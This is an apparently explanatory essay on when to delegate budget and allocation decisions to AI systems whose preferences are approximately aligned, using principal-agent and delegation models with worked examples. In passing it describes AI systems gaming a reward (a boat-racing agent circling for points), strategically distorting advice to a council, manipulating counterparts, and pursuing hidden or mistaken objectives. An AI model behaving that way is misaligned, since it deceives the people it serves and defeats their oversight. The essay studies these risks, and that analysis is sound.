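# Delegating allocation decisions to AI systems with approximately aligned preferences

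## What does it mean for an AI to be approximately aligned?

An allocation decision divides something scarce among uses or people, such as a pension fund's money among investments, a hospital's beds among patients or a city's budget among services. People have long left many of these decisions to others who know more or have more time, and they now leave some to AI systems. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, already negotiate for clients, prepare the information behind lending decisions and advise households on saving. The field of AI alignment tries to bring a system's ranking of outcomes closer to that of the people it serves, but nobody can expect the two to match exactly. Anyone deciding whether to delegate therefore needs to know how close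 the rankings must be, which depends on how closeness is defined.

### The fund manager

When a woman hands her savings to a fund manager, he is the *agent*, who makes decisions on behalf of her, the *principal*. Economists describe each person's preferences with a *utility function*, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Hers might rise with her expected retirement income and fall with the risk of losing it. His also rises with the fees he collects. The difference between the two functions is his *preference error*, and if it is small, he is *approximately aligned* with her.

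Suppose the best portfolio available to him would score 100 on her utility function and he picks one that scores 96. Her *regret*, in the technical sense, is the 4 points of welfare she loses because he did not choose the best one.

She also has to decide how much *discretion* to give him, meaning which choices he may make without asking. If he must call her before every trade, she saves no time and gets little benefit from his judgment. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that an agent needs this freedom to be useful, but can use it to do damage when its goals diverge from the principal's. His *reach*, the range of options and problems open to him, may also differ from hers. For example, he can buy into funds closed to private savers.

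The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent to act as the principal would wish. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the classic account. It opens with Adam Smith's remark that company directors will not watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own. The principal can offer incentives and pay for monitoring, and the agent can pay for guarantees of good conduct ("bonding"). Some divergence nearly always remains, and Jensen and Meckling call its cost to the principal the "residual loss". This loss is the regret, expressed in money, that remains after both sides have spent as much on monitoring and guarantees as is worthwhile.

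Imperfect alignment is normal when people delegate to other people, and they accept it all the time. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: savers pay advisers fees they would rather not pay, and patients rely on doctors who give their case less thought than they would like.

### How an AI differs from an employee

An employer takes an employee's goals, such as paying a mortgage or having free evenings, largely as given, and uses pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal to influence what the employee does. Korinek and Balwit argue that the task is more fundamental with an AI, because whoever builds the system has to supply its goals. They identify three steps that can go wrong: the principal has to work out what she wants, which people often find hard; she has to convey it to the system; and the system has to turn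 the goal into suitable actions. Their example of a failure at the second step is a man who tells his phone at 11 p.m. to "call Jon", meaning his brother, and wakes his boss because his brother is in the contact list as Jonathan.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) observes that an AI and its designer share a goal in principle, since the designer sets it. In practice, designers write down goals that suit the circumstances they thought of but may be wrong in others. For example, OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which it collected by circling the targets without ever finishing the race. The paper compares such reward functions to contracts, which also leave things out. An order for peas does not mention hurricanes, but courts and custom fill the gap if a hurricane destroys the crop. A reward function has no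 such backing unless someone builds it in. The paper concludes that misspecified goals are routine and largely unavoidable.

Training can still shape an AI's preferences quite precisely when someone knows exactly what to aim for. Buchanan and Foster *fine-tuned* Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, towards a chosen degree of risk aversion, meaning that they adjusted its internal parameters with further training. When they aimed for 0.0045 on their scale, they got 0.00456; when they aimed for 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, they got 0.000087. This is impressive control, but only over a single number and for one-word choices between portfolios. The researchers had also written down the utility function beforehand, whereas a city rarely has one for its residents.

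The contrast with employees is also less sharp than it looks, as Korinek and Balwit acknowledge in a footnote. They describe pay as a workaround for employers, who cannot reprogram an employee's dislike of hard work, and point out that programmers also use workarounds when the software they build on is hard to change. They add that parents and military leaders do try to instil goals directly. The contrast also weakens when an organisation buys a finished model, because someone else has shaped the model's preferences and the buyer can only instruct it.

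Such a buyer may not even be able to motivate the AI system by offering it outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured which outcomes each of seven language models preferred. The models then wrote texts for a mock competition in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the text won. Blind language-model judges preferred the texts written for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By contrast, urging the models to do well produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons.

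### A budget of 100 units

A small example makes the idea of closeness exact. A city has 100 units of budget to divide among clinics, schools and flood defence. Call the three amounts x1, x2 and x3. The true welfare of the residents is

W = 0.5 ln(x1) + 0.3 ln(x2) + 0.2 ln(x3)

The numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are *welfare weights*, which set how much each use counts. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time its input doubles. Increasing the clinics' funding from 10 units to 20 therefore does as much good as increasing it from 20 to 40, although the second increase takes twice as many units. Economists call this diminishing returns. The first units pay for emergency care, and later ones shorten a waiting list.

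Falling returns also explain why the city should not put everything into clinics, even though they carry the largest weight. One more unit on any line adds roughly that line's weight divided by what the line already has. With an even three-way split, another unit adds about 0.015 at the clinics and 0.006 at flood defence, so money should move from flood defence to the clinics. The best split is the one where an extra unit adds the same amount everywhere. This happens at 50, 30 and 20, where 0.5/50, 0.3/30 and 0.2/20 all equal 0.01. With a welfare function of this shape, the best split is proportional to the weights. The regret of any other split is W at 50, 30 and 20 minus W at that split.

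The example treats the residents as one principal with one agreed set of weights, so it sets aside Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct alignment (with the goals of the AI's operator) and social alignment (with the goals of everyone affected).

### Four kinds of closeness

Now let an AI divide the budget according to its own utility function, U. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential paper on how trained systems acquire goals, offers a definition of approximate alignment: the system's objective and the intended one are "approximately the same function", with some error left over because the system has to represent the goal internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) does not fix a measure for "approximately", and at least four are in use. (All of them presuppose that U and W are on the same scale, since doubling every number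 in U would change none of the AI's choices.)

The most demanding definition requires U to be close to W on every outcome. U must never differ from W by more than some small number ε on any split, including splits that nobody has proposed. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) bases its "ε-misaligned" agent on a bound of this sort. The assumption is convenient for proving theorems, but testing a sample of budgets cannot establish it.

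Testing can establish only that an AI system is close to aligned on average over the cases tested. Current training methods have a similar limit, because they select a system for how well it behaves on the training data and do not directly control the goal behind that behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* illustrates this with a room where a button always turns on a lamp and nothing else can turn it on. A system that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight would behave identically there, but they would behave differently once a second switch for the lamp appeared.

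An AI can also value the right goods with slightly wrong weights. If its weights are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 instead of the true ones, it will choose 45, 35 and 20. Buchanan and Foster found something similar when they had twelve real models choose among portfolios. Every model preferred higher returns and lower risk, so all of them valued the right goods. But the weight on risk varied by a factor of nearly four across models, which is too much to call slight, and a saver would get a different portfolio depending on which model she asked.

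Finally, the AI may have the right weights on most goods but zero weight on one, which is an *omission error*. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the general case, in which the principal cares about L attributes of the world but the AI's reward function covers only J < L of them. In the city, the AI would put 0.5 on clinics, 0.3 on schools and nothing on flood defence, which someone adding up the correct weights might call four-fifths right.

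These measures can disagree even in this small example. The AI with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 is not close on every outcome, because the logarithm has no lower bound, so the gap between U and W grows without limit as the clinics' share approaches zero. The AI that omits flood defence could still rank every budget in a test just as the residents do. This would happen if every test budget gave flood defence 20 units, because the missing term would then always be 0.2 ln(20), or about 0.6, and adding a constant does not change a ranking.

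Different kinds of closeness have different consequences for regret, so the city learns very little from hearing that a system is approximately aligned unless it also knows how closeness is measured.

### Wrong values, wrong facts, poor choices

An AI with the right preferences can still allocate resources badly. If an AI gives flood defence only 10 units, it may be putting too little weight on flood defence. But it may also have the right weights and rely on an old map that wrongly shows the river as harmless, or have the right weights and the right map but stop searching before it finds the best split. Tětek and colleagues distinguish these as misaligned agents, "ignorant" agents and imperfect optimisers, and add a fourth type that discounts the future at the wrong rate. A single decision usually isn't enough to tell which type of agent made it. Similarly, if a doctor undertreats a patient,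 that alone usually doesn't show whether she was saving her own time, had misread the scan or was exhausted.

Errors in a system's beliefs, search and preferences need different remedies. Better data can correct its beliefs and more computing power can extend its search, but neither corrects its preferences. Errors can also mask one another. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes a cleaning robot whose real objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. The robot cleans well, but correcting its false belief would make it stop.

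### Whether there is a utility function to compare

Everything above assumes that U exists, which is doubtful for present AI systems. *Utility Engineering* (2025) made the case that it does. It collected language models' choices across many scenarios and found that a single utility function could describe them, with a better fit for more capable models.

Later tests have found less consistency. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took statements from that study, wrote each in seven versions from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and 30 unrelated statements. If a model's values are coherent, it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences met that standard. The rate ranged from 10.1% for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus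 4.6 with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The test is strict, since one small dip fails the whole sequence, and the win rates did mostly rise with desirability. The models seem to prefer more desirable versions overall but rank them unreliably. Contrary to the earlier claim, larger models were not reliably more consistent.

Buchanan and Foster's results on ordering are more favourable, since their models almost never ranked portfolios in a circle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Yet adding a third option that was plainly worse than the other two changed how strongly a model preferred one of them, which could change its choice when the two were close. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studies a related use, in which a language model turns a person's description of their wishes into dollar values for another program to act on. It disputes that these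 values reflect a single stable utility function.

W is an idealisation too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people cannot always weigh their values against each other on one scale, and that they construct their preferences from reasons as they go. A resident asked how much schooling they would give up to prevent one drowning may not have an answer.

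Herrmann and colleagues accept that neural networks may not maximise any fixed utility function. They defend assuming that they do by arguing that if delegation is hard to justify with a consistent, transparent agent, it will be no easier to justify with an opaque one. This argument seems right for warnings against delegation, but it gives less support to reassuring results, because a theorem that a small preference error causes little loss does not cover a system whose preferences shift with the order of the options. Regret depends less on the assumption, at least on the AI's side, because computing it requires only W and the split that the AI actually chose.

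## When is a biased but better-informed AI the better decider?

Delegating the city's budget to an AI makes sense when the AI's bias reduces residents' welfare less than the council's ignorance would. The AI would divide the budget by slightly wrong weights, while the council would divide it without knowing how bad next winter's flu will be. Economists have had a simple model for comparing these two losses since the early 1980s.

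### One share, one bias

Suppose the council has to choose what share of the budget goes to clinics. The right share, s, depends on the flu, and as far as the council knows, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the clinics get a share y, the residents lose (y − s)², so missing by 0.2 does four times as much harm as missing by 0.1. The AI knows s exactly but puts too much weight on clinics and would give them s + b. We measure its preference error by its *bias*, b, which is the distance between its favourite choice and the right one. Bengt Holmström analysed delegation to a better-informed but biased agent in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984), and the version with squared losses has become the textbook case.

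If the AI decides, it misses by b every time, so the loss is b². If the council decides alone, its best guess is 0.5, the middle of the range, and the squared miss averages

∫₀¹ (0.5 − s)² ds = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

The AI is therefore the better decider when b² is less than 1/12, which means when b is below about 0.289. That is a lot of room. An AI that overfunds clinics by ten percentage points every single year has a loss of 0.010, about an eighth of what the unbiased council loses by guessing. (The model ignores the fact that a share cannot exceed 1. If the AI has to stop at 1, delegation costs slightly less and the threshold rises to about 0.33.)

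The largest bias at which the AI is still the better decider shrinks quickly as the council learns more. The 1/12 is the variance of s, which measures the council's uncertainty. If a good epidemiologist could tell the council that s lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the variance would fall to about 0.0033, and the AI would be the better decider only with a bias below 0.058. If the AI is also unsure about s, its own remaining variance has to be added to b². So an AI with any bias should not decide if it knows no more than the council does, at least ignoring the value of the council's time.

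### Asking for advice instead

If the council asks the AI for the right share and then decides for itself, a self-interested AI will skew its answer. A council that knows b is 0.1 and hears "0.6" will want to subtract 0.1. The AI can foresee this and say "0.7" instead, and the council can foresee that too, so precise answers stop being informative.

Some information still gets through. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium (when neither side gains by changing its strategy) a biased adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. With b = 0.1 there can be two ranges, "low" and "high", and the border between them has to be in the right place for the adviser to report honestly. Call the border c. On hearing "low" the council picks the middle of the low range, c/2, and on hearing "high" it picks (1 + c)/2. An adviser who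 sees that s is exactly at the border wants c + 0.1, and must find the two answers equally good, so c + 0.1 must lie halfway between them:

c + 0.1 = c/2 + 1/4, which gives c = 0.3

The council chooses 0.15 for every s below 0.3 and 0.65 for every s above it. Within a range of width w the squared miss averages w²/12, so the overall loss is 0.3 × 0.09/12 + 0.7 × 0.49/12, or about 0.031. Three ranges can't fit between 0 and 1, because each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.4. Once b reaches 0.25, even two don't fit, and the council learns nothing from the advice.

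| Bias b | Loss if the AI decides | Loss if the AI advises | Loss if the council decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

In this model, delegation beats advice whenever the advice is useful at all. When the council takes advice, its choices are right on average but coarse, and the coarseness does more harm than the AI's bias would have. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal prefers delegating to asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually also leaves her worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme.

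Whether the result carries over to AI systems is much less clear, because it depends on an adviser that distorts its advice strategically. If a system with a bias of 0.1 frankly recommends s + 0.1, a council that knows the bias can subtract it and get exactly s. The loss is then zero, so advice would be better than delegation. There is some reason to think that present models are closer to this frank adviser. In Zhou and Ackerman's mock competition, models wrote no better when an outcome they favoured was at stake. That tested effort rather than honesty, though, and a more capable system that foresees the council's correction could distort its advice strategically.

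Another limit is that the textbook agent simply knows s. Deimen and Szalay, in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2019), let the expert choose what to learn. An expert who decides learns which action is best for himself and takes it. An expert who can only advise may instead gather information that is useful to both sides, because the decision maker discounts advice based on information about what is best for the expert. An AI with a limited research budget might face a similar choice between studying what matters for its own objective and studying what matters for the residents, in which case delegating the decision would also change what the AI knows.

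### When nobody knows the bias

The council has been able to look up b so far. In practice it will have a range of guesses, and what counts is the average of b², not the square of the average b. The two differ by the variance:

average of b² = (average b)² + variance of b

An AI that overfunds clinics by 0.1 in half of all cases and underfunds them by 0.1 in the other half has an average bias of zero, but its expected loss is 0.010, the same as for an AI that always overfunds by 0.1. If the council thinks a new system is equally likely to be perfect or 0.4 too generous to clinics, the average bias is 0.2. A known bias of 0.2 would give an expected loss of only 0.040, but the uncertainty doubles this to 0.080, so delegating is barely better than guessing.

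Uncertainty about the bias also limits how far the council can correct for it. The council can subtract the average bias from an honest system's recommendation, but the variance of the bias remains. An auditor's report that a system is "unbiased on average" therefore covers only the part of the bias that the council could easily correct.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) builds this into a model of an ordinary user. The AI knows the details of the decision but makes the same choice for everyone. A user's loss from delegating therefore depends on how far the AI's choice is from the average person's ideal (b) and how far her own ideal is from the average person's (t). Her expected loss is the average of (b − t)². She can avoid it by making the decision herself, either with what she already knows or after spending time and effort studying the problem.

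A user can make the wrong decision about delegating if she misjudges the AI. The model by He and colleagues includes two such mistakes. In anthropomorphic projection, she expects the AI to choose roughly as people do, so she treats its bias as r × b, with r below 1. In self-projection, she imagines that the AI shares some of her personal tastes, so she underestimates t. Because her perceived loss is quadratic, even a modest misjudgment matters. If she thinks the bias is half its true size, she thinks the loss is a quarter of its true size.

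A better AI can leave people worse off if they underestimate its bias. Suppose a user who studies the problem herself loses 0.02 in total, counting her time and her remaining errors, and she believes the AI's bias is half its true size. If the true bias is 0.3, she thinks it is 0.15 and expects to lose 0.0225 by delegating, so she decides for herself and loses 0.02. If the developer then reduces the bias to 0.2, she thinks it is 0.1 and expects to lose only 0.01. She delegates and loses 0.04, twice as much as before the improvement. Similarly, people with unusual tastes can end up better off than people with ordinary ones, because they are less likely to delegate by mistake.

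People do mispredict what an AI will choose, at least in the laboratory. In a study by He and colleagues, participants made choices involving risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the model's average choice. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the participants' own average choice than to the model's. Participants who made different choices themselves also expected correspondingly different choices from the same model. Those with more experience of such systems predicted no better.

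It is unclear how much of this applies to current models. He and colleagues accept that newer models may choose more as people expect them to, which would reduce the error in the average prediction. They expect self-projection to last, which seems right. If a thousand users with different tastes each believe that one system shares their own, most of them must be wrong, however good the system is.

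### Yes-or-no decisions

When an AI sets a budget share, any bias causes some loss, because the AI can always move the share a little. Many other allocation decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether a hospital admits a patient. In these cases, a small bias may have no effect, and a slightly larger one may reverse the decision.

Herrmann and colleagues analyse delegation in terms of the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment and its reach, and they use an example to weigh accuracy against alignment. Alice can open a box or leave it shut. The box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and she gets nothing if she leaves it shut. On average the box is worth 2, so she opens it. Bob is better informed because, before deciding, he looks into another box and sees one of the three amounts, which he then knows is not in Alice's box. But he is also biased, since opening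 is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to Alice, with equal probability, and Alice can't tell which.

| Bob sees | Average value of opening | Bob with no bias | Bob with +4 | Bob with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | opens | opens | opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | opens | opens | leaves shut |
| 8 | −1 | leaves shut | opens | leaves shut |
| **Alice's expected payoff** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

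An unbiased Bob would earn Alice 2.33, more than the 2.00 she gets alone. With a bias of +4, Bob opens every box, as Alice would have done without him, so his information makes no difference and she still earns 2.00. With a bias of −3, he turns down bad boxes but also some that she would have been right to open, and she earns 1.83. The actual Bob earns her the average of these two amounts, about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

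Bob's decision changes only if his bias raises the value he places on opening by more than 1 or lowers it by more than 1.5, so a constant bias of 0.5 in either direction would do no harm. Here too the average is misleading, because Bob's biases of 4 and −3 average (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 but make him worse than no help.

Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a net score of losses minus gains, in which lower is better. They give Bob a total gain of 32/12, and so a score of −0.92 against Alice's −2.00. The version published in 2026 has the same figure. However, the outcomes in their own table add up to 43/12, which makes Bob's score −1.83. Alice should still keep the decision, but the scores are close. Expected payoff is the safer guide in any case, because the formal definition of the score counts only good boxes opened as gains, whereas the table also counts bad boxes left shut.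 Under the formal definition, Alice should not delegate even to an unbiased Bob.

Another example in the paper is meant to show that a misaligned expert can still be worth hiring. The box now holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. Its average value is negative, so Alice never opens it and earns nothing. Bob again sees what one other box holds, but he judges amounts by their square roots, so −400 counts as −20 and 225 as 15. Large losses therefore look smaller to him than to Alice, and he sometimes opens a box that she would refuse if she had his information. According to the paper's table, his choices still earn her $22.92 on average, compared with $29.17 from an expert who shared her values. She should hire him if he charges less than $22.92. The paper recommends hiring him for $50, which cannot be right if she cares about expected money, as the example assumes.

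### When more information makes things worse

In the budget model, the person in Alice's position always gains when the agent learns more. This rule can also fail for yes-or-no decisions. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) starts from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program gives each report of maltreatment a risk score. The highest scores automatically lead to an investigation, and social workers decide the other cases. The agent here is a social worker, who may have information about a family that the program lacks, but may also find investigations burdensome. The argument is the same if the agent is an AI.

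Suppose the county wants an investigation whenever the probability of harm is at least 30%, but the social worker would investigate only if it is at least 60%. They disagree about every case in between. Now suppose the program estimates the probability of harm in one case at 65%.

- If the social worker knows nothing more, he investigates, which is what the county wants.
- If he has a weak clue that moves the probability to either 55% or 75%, he drops the case at 55%, and the county would have wanted it investigated.
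- If he has a strong clue that moves it to either 10% or 90%, he drops the case at 10% and investigates at 90%. The county would agree both times.

This social worker needs a lot of extra knowledge to be the better decider, and is the worse one if he has only a little. Xu proves that in cases like this one, with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, delegation is strictly better for the principal only if the agent's information could lead to either action and she would make the same choice each time if she saw that information. The information therefore has to move the probability by more than the width of the range where they disagree, which here is 30 percentage points.

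This is a stricter test than asking whether the AI knows more than the person it replaces. A triage system might forecast better than the doctors and still do harm by taking over, if its extra knowledge mostly changes patients' forecasts within the range where its values and the doctors' lead to different choices.

### Delegating everything

So far the principal has known what kind of decision she is delegating. Herrmann and colleagues also consider *universal* delegation, where she would accept the AI's choice over her own on any problem.

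Take first an AI that shares her values and differs only in its beliefs. Here they use an earlier theorem by Kevin Dorst, Levinstein and others: she should delegate every problem if and only if she *totally trusts* the AI. Total trust means that if she learned that the AI expects some quantity X to be at least t, she would expect it to be at least t as well, for every quantity and every t. In symbols,

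E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

where E_π is her expectation and the E inside the brackets is the AI's.

For example, a principal thinks a flood is 50% likely, and knows that the AI will put it at 80% if a flood is coming and at 10% if not. She must bet on whether it will flood, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. If she places the bet herself, she expects to get 0. Delegating gets her 1, because the AI always bets on the right side, though it is never certain. She can totally trust this AI, because in both cases its forecast is closer to the truth than hers. Herrmann and colleagues use the same numbers for two unnamed states of the world.

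Now suppose the AI is overconfident, so that when it gives a flood a 95% chance, she would put the chance at only 80% after hearing its forecast. Total trust fails, which matters if the decision is whether to build a barrier that brings a benefit of 1 if the flood comes and wastes 9 if it doesn't. Building it makes sense only if the chance of a flood is above 90%, so the AI would build it and she would rightly object. She cannot let this AI make all of her decisions, but she might still be much better off letting it make most of them, since it may know far more than she does.

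The condition is stricter when values can differ too. Theorem 3.4 concerns an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and values. A principal should delegate every problem to this agent if and only if it strictly prefers one option to another whenever she would strictly prefer that option after learning exactly what the agent believes and values. Herrmann and colleagues call this near-perfect alignment. The agent's preferences can differ from hers only where she would be indifferent.

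The proof reaches this strong conclusion by constructing a decision that the person delegating should make herself. It starts with an AI that might have beliefs and values that would lead it to pick option B when she would want A. In the constructed decision, one option leads to A if the AI has those beliefs and values, and the other leads to B. If the AI doesn't have them, both options lead to the same fixed result. The choice matters only when the AI would choose wrongly, so she would do better by deciding for herself. She therefore can't be willing to delegate every problem.

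This works only if she might actually face the constructed decision. The theorem therefore assumes *richness*, meaning that if two options are available, then so is any option of the form "the one if X happens, the other if it doesn't". The theorem also makes smaller technical assumptions, for instance about how the agent breaks ties, but the result depends mainly on richness.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on rain. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The AI will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She believes it is far too cautious, and that rain is certain if it says 60% and impossible if it says 40%. She should let the AI decide whether to buy, whatever the price, because it never does worse than she would alone. At a price of 0.50, it buys exactly when it is going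 to rain. At 0.30 it always buys and at 0.90 it never does, and she would have done the same in both cases.

Yet they disagree about a ticket priced at 0.90 when the AI's forecast is 60%. She would want the ticket, since that forecast makes her sure of rain, but the AI refuses it. If richness held, this disagreement would lead to a loss, because she could also be offered a ticket at 0.90 that is valid only if the AI's forecast is 60%. On her own she would take it and gain 0.10 half the time, or 0.05 on average, but the AI would turn it down. Nobody selling ordinary rain tickets makes that offer, so she can safely delegate decisions about them.

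The disagreement in this example is about the chance of rain, as Herrmann and colleagues make explicit in the published version, so it does not show that a principal can tolerate an agent with different values. The other examples do show this, since the council should delegate the clinics' share to an AI with a bias of 0.1, and Alice should delegate her box to Bob when his bias is 0.5. In both cases, however, a richer set of problems would include some that the agent gets wrong.

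The theorem does not take into account how large the AI's bias is. An AI with a bias of 0.001 fails the condition, as does one with a bias of 0.5, although the council's loss on the clinics decision would be one millionth with the first and 0.25 with the second. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a misaligned agent will do worse than the principal on some conceivable problem, but hardly anyone needs a guarantee against that. For a principal considering handing over a whole class of decisions, or even all the large ones, it is more relevant to compare average results over the problems likely to come up, and Herrmann and colleagues recommend this weaker test for practical use.

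### Reach

A difficulty with the weaker test is that which problems come up may depend on who is deciding. An AI that negotiates thousands of contracts at once will receive offers, and may face disputes, that no council would.

Herrmann and colleagues give Alice and Bob the same values and beliefs but access to different boxes. Alice meets three kinds equally often. One is worth 2 on average, one is worth 0, and one has a negative value, so she leaves it shut. Her average payoff is about 0.67. Bob meets those three kinds and two more that Alice can't access, worth 2.5 and 5, all equally often. His average is 1.90. Alice should let Bob decide because he has access to better boxes. She would still gain if he were misaligned enough to keep up to 1.23 per box for himself.

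Access to better options can, in principle, make up for almost any bias. If the worst of Bob's options is better for Alice than the best of her own, she gains by delegating even if he is trying to hurt her. But Bob may also have access to far worse options than she does, so delegating can leave her worse off. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation and high-stakes automated negotiation as things that an AI's abilities could make possible. A principal who compares an AI with a human only on problems that both can handle will miss these effects, good and bad. She may also want to restrict the AI's options, which is a separate question from whether to delegate.

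When the same kind of decision keeps coming up, the principal can learn from experience whether to delegate it. Herrmann and colleagues treat this as a learning problem in which she sometimes decides and sometimes delegates, records how each case turned out, and gradually shifts towards whichever has done better. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning rule of this type settled on the right answer, most reliably when payoffs did not vary much. The method needs outcomes she can observe and mistakes she can tolerate, and they warn that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A council could try it on a few hundred small repair grants, but not on a flood barrier that it will build only once.

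## When does a small preference error cause a large loss?

In the earlier example, an AI that overfunded clinics by 0.1 lost the residents only 0.01, partly because the model assumed that the loss is the square of the error. The loss from a small preference error generally depends on the kind of error and on how quickly the returns from each use fall. An AI that misjudges every weight in a budget by a tenth can waste almost nothing, but one that omits a single use can waste more than half of the money, even if it has most of the weights right.

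### A guarantee for a single decision

Suppose the AI's utility function U and the residents' welfare function W differ by at most ε on every option available. The AI chooses option a, which has the highest U. The best option for the residents is a*. Then:

1. W(a) ≥ U(a) − ε, because the functions differ by at most ε at a.
2. U(a) ≥ U(a*), because the AI chose a.
3. U(a*) ≥ W(a*) − ε, because the functions differ by at most ε at a*.
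4. Therefore W(a) ≥ W(a*) − 2ε.

So the regret from one decision is never more than 2ε. Tětek and colleagues prove a version of this bound for agents that act over many periods, where the losses add up, and show that no smaller bound holds without further assumptions.

The factor of 2 arises because the AI can misjudge both options at once, in opposite directions. Suppose one flood barrier is worth 10 to the residents and another is worth 8.1. If the AI undervalues the first by 1 and overvalues the second by 1, it scores them at 9 and 9.1 and builds the wrong one. The residents lose 1.9, nearly twice the AI's error on either barrier. Random errors also cause losses on average. Tětek and colleagues consider an AI that misjudges each option by ε in a random direction and must choose between two options whose true values differ by 2ε. It scores them equally a quarter of the time. If it picks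 the worse option whenever that happens, its average loss across all cases is ε/2.

The guarantee requires the AI's values to be close to the humans' on every available option, but disagreement about impossible budgets does no harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that controls two railway switches. Three of the four settings are worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the humans, and the fourth makes two trains collide and is worth 0. The AI agrees exactly about the first three but values the collision at 1, so it chooses the collision. Here ε is 1, so the guarantee only limits the loss to 2, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

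An error can also look small because it is compared with the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves between three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth some large number M. The agent can reach the goal only through the stepping stone, and afterwards it must spend a long time in the common state before it can try again. Its designer wants a high average reward per step. If the agent's reward function credits the stepping stone with even a small fraction of M, the agent stays there permanently and earns −1 at every step, the worst possible average. Such errors arise easily when an AI learns from people's choices, because people often choose things as a means to something else. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy.

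This example is consistent with the 2ε guarantee. Suppose M is 1,000 and each round trip takes about 10,000 steps. An agent that behaves as intended averages a reward of about 0.1 per step, so the agent on the stepping stone has a regret of about 1.1. To cause this, the reward function has to overvalue the stepping stone by just over 1.1. That error is tiny compared with 1,000, but it is as large as the regret, and the guarantee allows a regret of up to twice the error. It makes sense to compare ε with the difference between good and bad results in the decision at hand, which is about 1.1 here, rather than with the largest number in the reward function.

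### Slightly wrong weights

For the city's budget, we can calculate the regret exactly. Write w1, w2 and w3 for the true weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) and v1, v2 and v3 for the AI's weights, which also add up to 1. Since the best split under either set of weights is proportional to them, the regret is

Σ wᵢ ln(100wᵢ) − Σ wᵢ ln(100vᵢ) = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ)

where Σ means adding up the three uses. The right-hand side is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the true weights and the assumed ones, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the two sets generally changes the result, so the order matters, and here the true weights come first.

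We can express this regret as a lost share of the budget. Cutting the whole budget by 1% lowers each logarithm by about 0.01, and W by the same amount because the weights add up to 1. More exactly, a regret of R is as bad as losing a share 1 − e^(−R) of the budget and spending the rest optimally.

Take an AI with weights of 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22. Its regret is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.33) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.22) ≈ 0.0527 − 0.0286 − 0.0191 = 0.0050

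This is equivalent to losing 0.5% of the budget, or 1 million out of 200 million, even though each of the AI's weights is off by 10%. Doubling the errors, which makes the weights 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, raises the loss to 2.0%, about four times as much.

The loss starts so low because the first unit that the AI moves away from the best split costs next to nothing: the schools gain almost exactly what the clinics lose. Each further unit costs more than the one before, as the clinics run short and the schools have less and less use for the money. For small errors, the regret is approximately

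½ Σ (vᵢ − wᵢ)²/wᵢ

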